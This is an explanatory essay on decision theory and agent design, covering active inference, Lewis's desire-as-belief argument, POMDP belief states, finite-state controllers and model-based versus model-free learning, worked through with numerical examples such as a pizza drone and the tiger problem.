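Levine compares active inference with expected utility theory, and the two start in the same way. Both kinds of agent have a world model and a belief about the hidden state of the world, which they update after each observation. A utility maximiser computes the new belief with Bayes's rule. An active inference agent considers only beliefs of some simple form, and adopts the belief *q* with the lowest *free energy*:

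$$F(q, x) = KL\big(q \,\|\, P(z \mid x)\big) - \log P(x)$$

Here *x* is the observation, *z* is the hidden state, and *P* comes from the agent's model before it takes the observation into account. *KL* is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another and is zero only if they are the same. The last term, −log *P*(*x*), is the *surprise* of the observation, which is large if the agent's model gave the observation a low probability. The surprise doesn't depend on *q*, so the agent lowers its free energy by bringing *q* closer to the distribution over *z* that Bayes's rule would give.

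Suppose the pizza drone has a new map and gives it a 0.5 chance of being right. The drone would see a water tower ahead with probability 0.7 if the map is right and 0.3 if it is wrong, and it does see one. Bayes's rule then raises its confidence in the map from 0.5 to 0.7. Using natural logarithms, the free energy of the old belief is 0.09 + 0.69 = 0.78 and that of the new belief is 0 + 0.69 = 0.69, so an active inference agent also moves to 0.7. The two agents reach different beliefs only if the exact answer is too complicated for the forms of belief that the active inference agent can use. Levine notes that free energy can be calculated without summing over every possible state, which means this method needs less computation in a large world.

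The goal enters when the agent chooses a policy. Instead of a utility function, an active inference agent has a *goal distribution* *g*, which gives a probability to each observation it might receive. In Levine's example, a creature's goal distribution puts nearly all its probability on a body temperature of 37°C, so cold is surprising by that standard and the creature puts on a coat. The agent favours policies with a low *expected free energy*:

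$$\mathcal{F}(\pi) = \sum_t E_\pi\big[-\log g(x_t)\big] - \sum_t I_\pi(z_t; x_t)$$

The first sum is the average surprise, measured against *g*, of the observations the agent predicts under policy π. The second is how much information the agent expects those observations to give it about the hidden state.

Suppose the drone's camera will show either a doorstep or a road at the end of the flight. The probabilities of these under *g* are 0.9 and 0.1, so their surprises are 0.105 and 2.303. The drone's usual route ends at the right doorstep 80% of the time, whether or not the new map is right. If the drone follows the new map, it will reach the doorstep if the map is right and a road if it is wrong. The drone is 70% confident that the map is right.

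| | Expected surprise | Information about the map | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual route | 0.8 × 0.105 + 0.2 × 2.303 = 0.54 | 0 | 0.54 |
| New map | 0.7 × 0.105 + 0.3 × 2.303 = 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.15 |

The usual route is more likely to succeed, but the drone follows the new map to test whether the map is right.

### From probabilities to utilities and back

Without the information term, the drone would be an ordinary utility maximiser. Levine translates the goal distribution into a utility function by adding up the logarithms of *g*:

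$$u = \sum_t \log g(x_t)$$

A doorstep then has a utility of −0.105 and a road −2.303, so the drone would take the usual route. We can also translate in the other direction. If there are finitely many observations, any utility function over them gives a goal distribution:

$$g(x) = \frac{e^{u(x)}}{\sum_y e^{u(y)}}$$

For example, utilities of 1 for a doorstep and −10 for a road give the road a probability of about 0.000017. The logarithms of these probabilities are the original utilities minus a constant, which doesn't affect any choice.

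*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth, 2021) gives a similar translation for utilities over states of the world. A commenter asked what happens if utility has no upper limit, such as when every extra paperclip adds 1. The sum in the formula is then infinite, so no probability distribution matches the utility function. Wentworth's answer is to drop the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. We can then still compare outcomes, but the goal is no longer strictly a probability distribution.

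Another commenter, AlexMennen, points out that this translation is not a Jeffrey rotation, because we can write *g* without knowing what the agent believes. The drone needs both its forecast of reaching a doorstep with the new map (0.7) and the probability its goal distribution assigns to a doorstep (0.9). A photograph of a doorstep in front of the camera would satisfy the goal, a weakness it shares with other utility functions over observations.

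The information term changes the agent's behaviour. According to Levine, a utility maximiser values information only for what it can do with it. If the drone had a hundred deliveries left, a full expected utility calculation might also favour testing the map. Levine describes the information term as a substitute for such planning that needs less computation. But on the drone's final flight, knowing whether the map is right would be of no use, and the active inference drone would still risk the pizza to find out.

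The term also makes the scale of the utilities matter. Multiplying all of a utility maximiser's utilities by ten doesn't change its choices. But with utilities of 1 and −10, the expected surprise here is 2.2 for the usual route and 3.3 for the new map. The information is still worth only 0.61, so the drone now takes the usual route. An engineer who writes a goal distribution therefore also decides how many failed deliveries a piece of information is worth.

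### Where the information term comes from

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, show that curiosity does not follow from the principle that an agent which minimises free energy now should also minimise it in the future. Supporters of active inference often argue that it does. Millidge and colleagues extend the ordinary free energy to future observations in what they consider the most natural way, and find that the result discourages exploration. An agent that minimises ordinary free energy tries to account for what it observes while changing its beliefs as little as possible, and an agent that minimises the extended version is also reluctant to change them.

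The standard expected free energy equals Millidge and colleagues' quantity minus the expected information gain. The 0.61 that sent the drone to the new map therefore comes from how the standard formula is defined. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) also distinguishes the average free energy of future observations from the formula used in the literature. Millidge and colleagues object only to the claim that the theory requires rewarding an agent for gaining information, not to the reward itself.

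They propose to minimise the divergence between the future that the agent predicts and the future that it desires. This keeps the information term but changes the role of *g*. Suppose the drone has two routes that would teach it nothing. The first always ends at the doorstep, and the second ends there nine times out of ten. The expected free energy is 0.105 for the first route and 0.33 for the second, so a standard agent takes the first. But the divergence from *g* is 0.105 for the first route and 0 for the second, because *g* gives the doorstep a probability of 90%. The new objective would therefore make the drone prefer the second route, which leaves one pizza in ten on the road. A goal distribution works like a utility function only if the agent doesn't treat it as a target for how often each outcome should happen.

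Millidge and colleagues describe their agent as having two models, one of what is likely to happen and one biased towards what it wants. They think the standard formula implicitly needs two models as well.

### The dark room

If an agent only minimised surprise relative to its own forecasts, it should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. The drone could cover its lens in the hangar and predict a black image with certainty. Levine gives the two standard answers to this objection. First, the drone learns nothing from a black image, so it gets no credit for information. Second, a black image is very surprising relative to the goal distribution. If *g* gave it a probability of 0.001, each black image would add 6.9 to the drone's expected free energy.

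The second answer works only if the goal distribution differs from the forecast. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum argue in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* that people have confused two theories. In "optimistic" predictive processing, an agent has only one set of predictions, some of which are optimistic and resist revision. For example, it predicts a full stomach, so when it gets hungry in the dark room, it can correct the error only by going out to eat. In "preference" predictive processing, which they trace to a 2015 paper by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues, the agent scores policies by their expected free energy, as the drone does.

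The optimistic theory removes goals as a separate component. Its defenders hold that there is "no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions", a view often called the "desert landscape". On this view, a hungry rat presses a lever because it expects not to be hungry in the future, and so expects itself to press.

In *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) object that a single state can't represent both that my hand is by my side and that I want it to be holding a mug. The theory deals with this by giving the prediction more weight than the senses until the movement is complete. But people can correct a reaching movement while they make it, so they must track where the hand really is. Yon and colleagues also mention people with addictions who expect no pleasure from a drug but feel compelled to take it, and people with obsessive-compulsive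 disorder who have strong urges to do things they believe will have no effect.

Junker and colleagues add an argument from Klein about learning. Suppose an agent drinks because it predicts "when I am thirsty, I drink water". This prediction has to resist evidence, or after a long thirst the agent might conclude that it doesn't drink when thirsty. But the prediction should change if the agent learns that the water is contaminated. The agent could have a built-in exception for contamination, but it would need another for nearly every situation it might meet. An agent with separate desires can keep its other beliefs and stop wanting the water.

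Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, develop the reply that some predictions, which they call "first priors", take priority over others. This may explain why those predictions lead to action. But a prediction that no longer changes in response to evidence is not much use as a forecast, so the agent still needs other predictions to forecast what will happen.

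The preference theory avoids these problems because it stores goals separately. In the usual computer models, according to Junker and colleagues, a matrix called A stores what the agent expects to observe in each state, B stores how its actions change the state, and C stores its preferred observations. Suppose an agent prefers red to blue and explores an entirely blue world. It revises A to predict blue everywhere, but its preference for red in C stays the same. Friston and colleagues describe such preferences as prior beliefs, but in this literature a "belief" is any probability distribution, whatever the agent uses it for.

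Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, agree that active inference models of decision-making include desires, although models of movement control need not. They identify terms in the decision-making models for what an agent wants and how strongly, and simulate an agent that leaves a dark room for different reasons, including to seek information or reward. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) calls the preference term "utility".

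Active inference therefore eliminates the separate goal only in its optimistic version, which makes it hard to explain how an agent can want one thing while believing another. In the version that can plan, the utility function remains under another name, with a value for information added. An engineer could tell whether the number 0.9 next to "doorstep" in such a drone was a forecast or a goal only by checking whether the drone responds to failed deliveries by changing the number or by changing its route.

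### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

The philosopher David Lewis accepted the *Humean* view, named after David Hume, that desires move us to act and beliefs only tell us how to satisfy them. His opponents thought that believing something to be good could be enough to make a person want it. In 1988 Lewis expressed one version of their view as an equation. Let *V*(*A*) be how much an agent desires *A*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *Å* be the proposition that *A* would be good. The desire-as-belief thesis is then

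$$V(A) = P(\text{Å})$$

If this is right, an agent's probabilities already include its desires, and it doesn't need a separate utility function. Lewis argued that no rational agent could satisfy the equation except in trivial cases. In *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), Bradley and Stefánsson set out the simplest form of his argument, from a later paper:

1. *Desire as belief.* *V*(*A*) = *P*(*Å*), both before and after the agent learns something.
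2. *Invariance.* Learning that *A* is true does not change how desirable *A* is.
3. After learning *A*, the agent's probability for *Å* is *P*(*Å* | *A*), so by line 1 this is also how much it now desires *A*. By line 2 it desires *A* as much as before, so *P*(*Å* | *A*) = *P*(*Å*). In other words, *A* and *Å* are independent.
4. Now suppose the agent learns only that at least one of *A* and *Å* is true. This raises *P*(*Å*) but leaves *P*(*Å* | *A*) unchanged, so the two are no longer independent.
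5. An agent that updates by Bayes's rule therefore can't satisfy both line 1 and line 2 whatever it learns.

For example, let *A* be "it will rain tomorrow" and *Å* be "rain tomorrow would be good". Suppose a gardener gives each probability 1/2 and considers them independent, so each of the four combinations has probability 1/4. A reliable friend then tells her that at least one of them is true. Three combinations remain, each with probability 1/3, and *Å* is true in two of them. By line 1, she should now desire rain to degree 2/3. But if she then learned that it will rain, she should desire it only to degree 1/2, which contradicts line 2. Lewis kept Invariance and rejected desire as belief.

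### Is Invariance true?

Bradley and Stefánsson reject Invariance instead, because it conflicts with Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis was using. On the usual interpretation, Jeffrey's desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be, and something we already know is no longer news. Suppose that surviving the day is 100 units better than dying, and that hearing nothing new has a desirability of 0. If a patient has a 50% chance of surviving, the news that she will survive has a desirability of 50, and the news that she will die has a desirability of −50. If her chance is 99%, the figures are 1 and −99. As she becomes certain that she will live, the desirability of surviving falls to 0, although she still considers it 100 units better than dying.

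Lewis had defended Invariance by considering complete descriptions of possible cases, including what is good in them. He imagined a case in which pain is the only good thing and everyone is about to suffer terribly. He said he would value this case highly, because pain is good in it, while thinking it almost certainly false. His actual opinion about pain would affect how probable he thought the case was, but not how much he valued it.

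Bradley and Stefánsson reply that this argument needs propositions that evaluate themselves, such as "all this is the case, and it would be good if all this were the case". The gardener can believe that rain would be good without having a view on whether it would be good for rain to be good. Bradley and Stefánsson describe a framework that separates the facts about a world from the values of those facts. We can state the desire-as-belief thesis in this framework, which has no self-evaluating propositions.

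Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, also argues that the proof is unsound, because one of its essential assumptions is false by Lewis's own principles. *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997) proves a stronger version of Lewis's result but describes several ways to avoid it. One is to adopt a version of causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would cause rather than by what learning of it would indicate.

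### Degrees of goodness

Bradley and Stefánsson nevertheless reject the simple equation for another reason. Suppose two friends fall overboard and are likely to drown. You are almost certain that it would be good to save one of them, so by the equation your desire to save that friend is close to 1. Saving both seems about twice as desirable, so the equation would require a probability close to 2, but probabilities can't exceed 1. If six friends fell in and saving all of them were six times as desirable as saving one, your probability that it would be good to save any particular friend could be at most 1/6. Switching to causal decision theory doesn't help, because the effect of saving both friends is also about twice as good as the effect of saving one.

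Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposed a thesis that allows for degrees of goodness. If *G<sub>i</sub>* is the proposition that the world is good to degree *i*, then

$$V(A) = \sum_i i \cdot P(G_i \mid A)$$

If a world in which one friend survives is good to degree 1, and a world in which both survive is good to degree 2, then saving both is twice as desirable as saving only one. Broome thought that Humeans and their opponents could both equate desirability with goodness in this way and still disagree about whether people's desires ultimately determine how good a world is.

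Bradley and Stefánsson show that the equation follows from Jeffrey's formula once every possible world has a degree of goodness. A function that gives each world a degree of goodness is a utility function, so the equation does not remove the utility function. Broome has renamed its numbers, but we still need them to calculate what the agent wants.

The equation also seems to imply Invariance, since learning *A* doesn't change any probability that is conditional on *A*. Bradley and Stefánsson solve this by letting the meaning of "good to degree *i*" depend on the agent's current desirabilities. When the patient was 99% sure of surviving, the worlds in which she lives had an average desirability of 1. Once she is certain, their average is 0, so "the world is good to degree 1" now picks out different worlds. Hájek and Pettit (2004) had already argued in *Desire Beyond Belief* that Lewis's results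 do not apply if goodness depends partly on the agent's state of mind. But then we need to know how desirable the agent finds each world before we can tell what its beliefs about goodness are about.

Beliefs about goodness might still cause an agent's desires, and Bradley and Stefánsson think Lewis's opponents can say so. An engineer could build a delivery drone on this principle that stores an estimate of how good each outcome is and revises it when customers complain. The drone would still need a rule that makes it choose the action it expects to be best, because without one it could be certain that deliveries are good and never make any.

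## Does an agent that sees only part of the world have to store probabilities?

The pizza drone sees only what its camera shows, and two streets may look the same. It therefore often can't choose its next move from the latest image alone and has to remember something about the flight so far. In the standard theory, it remembers a probability for each place it might be. But some agents do equally well by remembering much less, and a few need no probabilities while they run.

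### The belief state

Researchers usually model such an agent with a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by its states, actions and observations, together with three functions:

- *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′.
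- *O*(*s*′, *a*, *o*) is the probability that the agent then observes *o*.
- *R*(*s*, *a*) is the expected reward for taking action *a* in state *s*.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. The agent knows all three functions and plans to collect as much reward as it can, so the reward serves as its utility function.

A *belief state* *b* gives a probability *b*(*s*) to each state. After each action and observation, the agent updates it in three steps. It predicts where the action has taken it, by adding up all the ways of reaching each state. It then weights each state by how likely the observation would be there. Finally, it divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1:

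$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, a robot is in a row of four squares and wants to reach the third. It recognises the third square when it gets there, but the others look alike. When it tries to move, it goes the right way 90% of the time and the opposite way 10% of the time, and it stays where it is if it hits a wall. Suppose it starts on one of the other three squares, moves east and doesn't see the goal:

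| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 (goal) | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Predict | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| Weight by the observation | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.300 |
| Renormalise | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |

If the agent moves east again and still doesn't see the goal, the probability that it is in square 4 rises to 0.736. It should now move west, which has a 68% chance of reaching the goal, compared with 22% for moving east.

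The only past information the update uses is the old belief state. If two different histories lead to the same belief state, each later observation and reward has the same probability after both, so the same plan is best. Statisticians call a summary like the belief state a *sufficient statistic*. An agent that keeps its belief state up to date can therefore discard the rest of its history.

A belief state is sufficient but not necessary. An agent only has to tell two histories apart if they require different actions, now or later, and a belief state usually records many more differences than that. The robot in the corridor doesn't need one, because it sees the same thing after every move until it reaches the goal. Its designer could therefore work out the best moves beforehand and give it a list to follow.

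### The tiger problem

The robot's list works because the robot learns nothing from its observations until it has finished. In the best-known example from Kaelbling and colleagues, the agent can learn something useful before it acts. It stands in front of two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100. The agent can also listen for the tiger, which gives a reward of −1 and identifies the correct side 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the tiger is placed behind a random door and a new round begins.

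If the agent opens a door without listening, it loses 45 on average. Suppose it listens once and hears the tiger on the left. Opening the right-hand door then has an expected reward of

$$0.85 \times 10 + 0.15 \times (-100) = -6.5$$

If it listens again and hears the tiger on the left again, the probability that the tiger is there rises to

$$\frac{0.85^2}{0.85^2 + 0.15^2} \approx 0.970$$

and opening the right-hand door is now worth 0.970 × 10 − 0.030 × 100, or about 6.7. If the second report had been "right", the two would have cancelled out and left the probability at 0.5. The probability therefore depends only on how many more reports there have been on one side than on the other:

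| Lead of one side | Probability that the tiger is on that side | Expected reward for opening the other door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 9.4 |

A lead of three is safer but takes longer to reach, and the agent could have spent that time on another round. Over many rounds, an agent that opens at a lead of two earns about 1.08 per step, and one that waits for three earns 0.98.

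An agent can follow this policy with a counter that has five states, from −2 to 2. The counter starts at 0, goes up by 1 when the agent hears the tiger on the left, and goes down by 1 when it hears the tiger on the right. The agent opens the right-hand door at 2 and the left-hand door at −2, then resets the counter to 0. It stores no probabilities and never uses Bayes's rule, but it makes the same choices as an agent that updates a belief state and opens a door when the probability that the tiger is behind the other one reaches 0.970.

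Kaelbling and colleagues reached the same policy by computing the best action for every belief state, in a version of the problem where later rewards count for less. They found that they could redraw the solution as a small graph. An agent that follows the graph stores its current node and updates it after each report. If it starts with no idea where the tiger is, it listens until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, as the counter does.

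Anyone who knows that the reports are 85% reliable can translate the counter's states into probabilities. For instance, a count of 1 means a probability of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left. But the counter stores neither the reports' reliability nor the rewards, which the designer used to decide that a lead of two was enough. Like the trained drone, the counter would therefore not change its behavior in response to a higher penalty. If the penalty for opening the tiger's door were 1,000 instead of 100, it would still open a door at a lead of two and lose about 20 on average.

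### When a small memory is enough

The counter is a *finite-state controller*, which has a fixed number of memory states, a rule for choosing an action and a rule for moving to the next memory state. Such a controller can match the best possible policy if we can sort the belief states the agent might reach into a finite number of groups, each with an action that is best for every belief state in it. After that action, each possible observation must also move every belief state in the group to the same next group.

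The number of groups is hard to predict. Kaelbling and colleagues note that no one knows a general limit on the size of the graph, even for small problems. When they reduced the reliability of listening from 85% to 65%, the agent had to wait for a lead of five, so a counter would need 11 states instead of five.

Some problems have no optimal controller of any finite size. Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto (2019) prove in *The Complexity of POMDPs with Long-run Average Objectives* that when the goal is a high long-run average reward, some finite controller always comes within any chosen margin of the optimum. But no algorithm can calculate the optimum to a chosen accuracy for every such problem. When the goal concerns what happens infinitely often, there are problems where an agent with unlimited memory is certain to succeed but every agent with finite memory has no chance.

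Storing exact belief states would not help a real machine with such problems. According to *Divergent Predictive States* (2021), even a process with a few hidden states generally leads to infinitely many belief states. A computer has to round them off, so it is also a finite-state controller, with a very large number of memory states organised as probabilities.

Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026), in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, calculate how much reward an agent must lose if its memory is too small. In their main example, an agent moves at random around a ring and has to name its position at every step. Sometimes a beacon tells it the position, and otherwise it learns only how far it has just moved. On a ring of 64 positions, an agent with 16 memory states can be right on at most a quarter of the steps without a beacon. When the readings are reliable, an agent with enough memory always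 knows exactly where it is, so it needs 64 memory states to tell the 64 positions apart, not to represent uncertainty.

Controllers with little memory often do well in practice. Kutay and colleagues built controllers with 4 to 16 memory states for 11 standard test problems. On five of them, the controller scored as well as a planner with the full belief state, and on three more it came within 1%. It did worst on a problem in which the observations reveal little about location, scoring 0.60 against the planner's 2.08. Each memory state stands for a typical belief state, which the controller uses to choose its action. But the memory state and the latest observation together determine the action and the next memory state, so an engineer could calculate every case in advance, store the results in a table and delete the probabilities.

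A simpler kind of memory is a record of the last few observations. On one of the same test problems, an agent with such a record scored 0, while the controller scored 33. In the tiger problem, no record of fixed length is always enough. Suppose the last five reports were left, right, left, right, right. If these are all the reports in the round, right leads by one and the agent should keep listening. If there was one earlier report, and it was "right", the lead is two and the agent should open the left-hand door. The counter can distinguish these cases, but an agent that remembers only five reports can't. This hardly matters here, because only 1.7% of rounds last longer than six reports.

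The record also has to include the agent's own actions, as *Finite Memory Belief Approximation for Optimal Control* (2026) points out. In the tiger problem, opening a door starts a new round, so earlier reports don't apply to the new round.

Whether a short record is enough depends on how quickly the distant past stops mattering. *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies* (2020) relates the loss from using a short record to how fast two agents with different initial beliefs come to agree after taking the same actions and seeing the same things. In *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs*, Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026) consider worlds in which any state can follow any other and any observation can occur in any state. They prove an upper bound on the loss that shrinks by a constant factor with each step added to the record. But each added step also multiplies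 the number of possible records. With two possible actions and two possible observations, there are 524,288 possible records of ten observations and the nine actions between them.

### Forecasts in place of hidden states

An agent can also keep probabilities without modeling hidden states. In *Predictive Representations of State*, Littman, Sutton and Singh propose that the agent store forecasts of what it would observe if it took various actions. They call each combination of actions and observations a *test*. A *predictive state representation* is a list of probabilities for a few tests, chosen so that the agent can calculate the probability of any other test from them.

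In one example, a system has five positions in a row. "Float" moves it one position left or right at random, and "reset" sends it to the right-hand end. The agent observes 1 if it resets when the system is already at the right-hand end, and 0 otherwise. Immediately after a reset, another reset is certain to give a 1. The chance falls to 0.5 after one or two floats and 0.375 after three or four, and it approaches 0.2 as the floats continue. A fixed-length record of recent actions and observations can't give all these forecasts exactly. An ordinary belief state can, by storing a probability for each of the five positions, but it is enough to store two forecasts, the chance of a 1 if the agent resets now and the chance if it floats once and then resets.

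Littman and colleagues prove that an agent never needs more tests than there are hidden states, even if it can calculate other forecasts only as weighted sums of the stored ones. Under that restriction, the example needs five tests. They also suggest that such forecasts may be easier to learn than hidden states, because the agent can compare them directly with its observations. The agent still has beliefs, but they are about its future observations.

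An agent that stores only forecasts of what it will observe can fail when its goal depends on something it can't observe. *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) describes an agent that carries loads along a corridor of five cells. It gets a reward for picking up a load at one end and another for putting it down at the other. It can see when it is at either end, but not whether it is carrying anything. Since the load doesn't affect what the agent will observe, its forecasts are the same with or without one. The closest approximation to the reward that fits these forecasts gives half the reward for being at either end, loaded or not. An agent that maximises this approximation walks to one end and stays there. In simulations it earned 0.6 on the real task, compared with 1.2 for an agent that moved at random and 4.5 for the best policy.

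Baisero and Amato found that 8 of 63 test problems, most of them standard, had rewards that such forecasts couldn't represent exactly. They solve this by storing some expected rewards along with the forecasts. Each is the probability of a test multiplied by the reward the agent would expect afterwards, much like the product of probability and value in Nesov's version of Jeffrey's theory. This works, but the agent's memory then depends on its goal as well as on the world. A finite-state controller could do the task with two memory states, "heading for the loading end" and "heading for the unloading end", and would need no forecasts or probabilities.

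### Ways of representing uncertainty

An agent that stores its uncertainty can do so in several forms. A full list of probabilities is exact but often too long to store. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes two common shortcuts, one of which is to assume a Gaussian, or bell curve, and store only its mean and variance. The robot looking for a charging station could do this. A Gaussian doesn't suit a robot described by Kaelbling and colleagues, which is almost sure it is in the same corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh, because the middle of the curve would fall between the two floors.

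The other shortcut is to store *particles*, which are sample states drawn in proportion to their probability. Particles can represent both floors, but they can miss unlikely states. After two reports of the tiger on the left, ten independent samples would all put it on the left about 74% of the time. In those cases, an agent that relied on them would think opening the right-hand door was completely safe.

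The agent may also be unsure of its world model. Suppose its hearing is either 85% or 65% reliable and it doesn't know which. It could keep an *ensemble*, a group of models that each make a prediction. After two reports on the left, the 85% model gives a probability of 0.97 that the tiger is there, and the 65% model gives 0.78. If the agent initially thought both models equally likely, it can combine these into a single probability of 0.89, at which opening the right-hand door loses 2.4 on average. Alternatively, it can keep both probabilities as a set, without deciding how likely each model is, and open a door only if both imply an expected gain. It would then wait until one side led by four reports, which protects it if its hearing is poor but wastes time if its hearing is good.

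The most compact option is to store only a best guess. Kaelbling and colleagues rejected this as a general method because a lost agent may need to ask for directions or look for a landmark, which it can do only if it knows it is lost. In the tiger problem, the best guess is that the tiger is on the left after either one or two reports from the left, but the agent should listen again after one report and open a door after two. An agent that listened once and treated its guess as certain would lose 7.5 per round on average, including the penalty for listening, whereas the five-state counter gains about 4.

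Sometimes a best guess is enough. Suppose the drone is hovering at an unknown position *x*, and the cost of aiming its box at point *a* is the square of the distance between them. If its belief about *x* has mean μ and variance σ², the expected cost is

$$E\big[(x-a)^2\big] = (\mu - a)^2 + \sigma^2$$

The drone can't change σ² by choosing a different *a*, so it should aim at μ, however uncertain it is. Zhu describes a well-known class of control problems in which the state changes linearly, the noise is Gaussian and the costs are quadratic. In these problems, the best controller acts at every step as if its estimate were the true state, which engineers call *certainty equivalence*. The controller gets its estimate from a *Kalman filter*, which uses the variance to weight each new reading. But the variance doesn't depend on what the readings turn out to be, so an engineer can calculate the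 weights beforehand, and the controller only has to keep track of its best guess.

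## What is gained and lost by keeping beliefs and goals in separate parts?

The counter in the tiger problem can't adjust to a new penalty, because it stores neither the penalty nor the reliability of the reports. An agent that stored them separately could replace one and keep the other. But it would need a model of its world, time to plan with that model, and some protection against the model's errors.

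### One number for what will happen and how good it is

Many model-free agents store *action values*. The action value *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward to expect from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as well as possible afterwards. The *Bellman equation*, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, relates each action value to the values of the actions that could come next:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

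As before, *R* is the immediate reward, *T* gives the probability of each next state, and γ discounts later rewards. *Q* combines the predictions in *T* and the rewards in *R* into a single number.

An agent can learn *Q* without storing *T*. In *Q-learning*, the agent takes an action, receives a reward *r*, reaches a state *s*′, and moves its estimate of *Q* for the original state and action part of the way towards *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′). It doesn't need to know the probabilities in *T* because the next states it experiences already occur with those probabilities.

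Suppose a robot mouse starts at a junction in a maze. The left turn leads to a room with one door to cheese (worth 10) and one to nothing. The right turn leads to a room with one door to nuts (worth 6) and one to water (worth 2). If γ is 0.9, turning left is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and turning right is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so the mouse turns left. As with the drone's 0.45 earlier, an engineer who found only the 9 couldn't tell how likely the prize was or how much it was worth.

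Now the engineer cuts the reward for cheese to 1. A mouse that plans with a map recalculates the value of turning left as 0.9 and turns right on its next run. A model-free mouse has to discover the change by eating the cheese. If it moves each estimate halfway towards the new figure, its next four runs go like this:

| Run | Value of the cheese door | Value of turning left | Value of turning right | Choice |
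|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 5.4 | left |
| 2 | 5.5 | 9 | 5.4 | left |
| 3 | 3.25 | 6.98 | 5.4 | left |
| 4 | 2.13 | 4.95 | 5.4 | right |

The value of turning left doesn't change on the first run, because the mouse has already left the junction by the time it tastes the cheese. If the cheese door were ten moves from the junction, that value would not start to fall until the eleventh run. Agents that store past experiences and learn from them repeatedly need fewer runs, but they still have to encounter the new reward first.

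### Rats that go off their food

In a similar experiment in 1981, the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind free. They then made some of the rats ill after eating the earned pellets, and others ill after eating the free ones, until each group refused to eat the kind paired with illness. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again but delivered no pellets, so that no rat could learn anything new about the results of pressing. The rats that refused the earned pellets pressed less than the others.

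A rat that had stored only a value for pressing would not have slowed down, because the lever had played no part in making it ill. These rats seem to have combined knowing that the lever produced a certain pellet with no longer liking that pellet. But Adams found in 1982 that long training removed the effect. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after the pellets had made them ill, while rats that had earned 500 kept pressing as much as rats that still liked the pellets.

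Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan suggested in 2005 that the brain both plans with a model and stores action values, and relies on whichever is more certain. After long training the stored values are reliable, so the animal uses them and saves the effort of planning. Henry Yin and colleagues had found in 2004 that rats with damage to one part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, still responded to a reward's loss of value after long training. This suggests that planning and habit depend on partly different brain areas. The effect of long training is harder to show in people, and Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts in 2018.

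### One goal or a hundred

How much an agent has to store depends on how many goals it has. Suppose the pizza drone flies over a city of 100 locations, can move in four directions from each, and always ends up where it meant to go. It might have one customer or a hundred, each at a different location:

| What the drone stores | One address | 100 addresses |
|---|---|---|
| A policy (one move for each location) | 100 entries | 10,000 |
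| Action values (one number for each move) | 400 | 40,000 |
| A map (where each move leads) and the addresses | 401 | 500 |

For a single address, the policy takes the least memory and the drone can follow it without calculating anything. For a hundred addresses, the map is far smaller than the policies, and each new customer adds one entry. If wind could carry the drone anywhere, the map would need a probability for every combination of location, move and next location, which is 40,000 numbers. It would then take less memory than the policies only if the drone had more than about 400 addresses. In practice, though, the map would usually need to list only neighbouring locations.

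These figures are for tables, and a neural network can share what it learns between goals. As Zhu notes, a single policy can take the goal as an input and serve many tasks. (Recent theorems show that a policy that does this well enough must encode a model of its world.)

A world model can be much smaller than a good policy, even for one goal. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) give the example of Go, whose nine rules fit on a page of code, although playing it well takes a large neural network. They argue that an AI should therefore need less data to learn how the world works than to learn the answer to every question about it. Once it has the model, it can generate as many practice examples as its computers allow.

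### Designs that separate them partly

*Successor features* keep the rewards separate but combine the world with the agent's own habits. Dayan introduced the basic idea in 1993, and André Barreto and colleagues developed this version in 2017. The designer first chooses some features φ that determine the reward, such as whether the mouse gets cheese, nuts or water, and gives each a weight in a list *w*. For each action, the agent then learns how much of each feature to expect if it afterwards follows its usual policy π:

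$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi_t \,\Big|\, s,a\Big], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a)\cdot w$$

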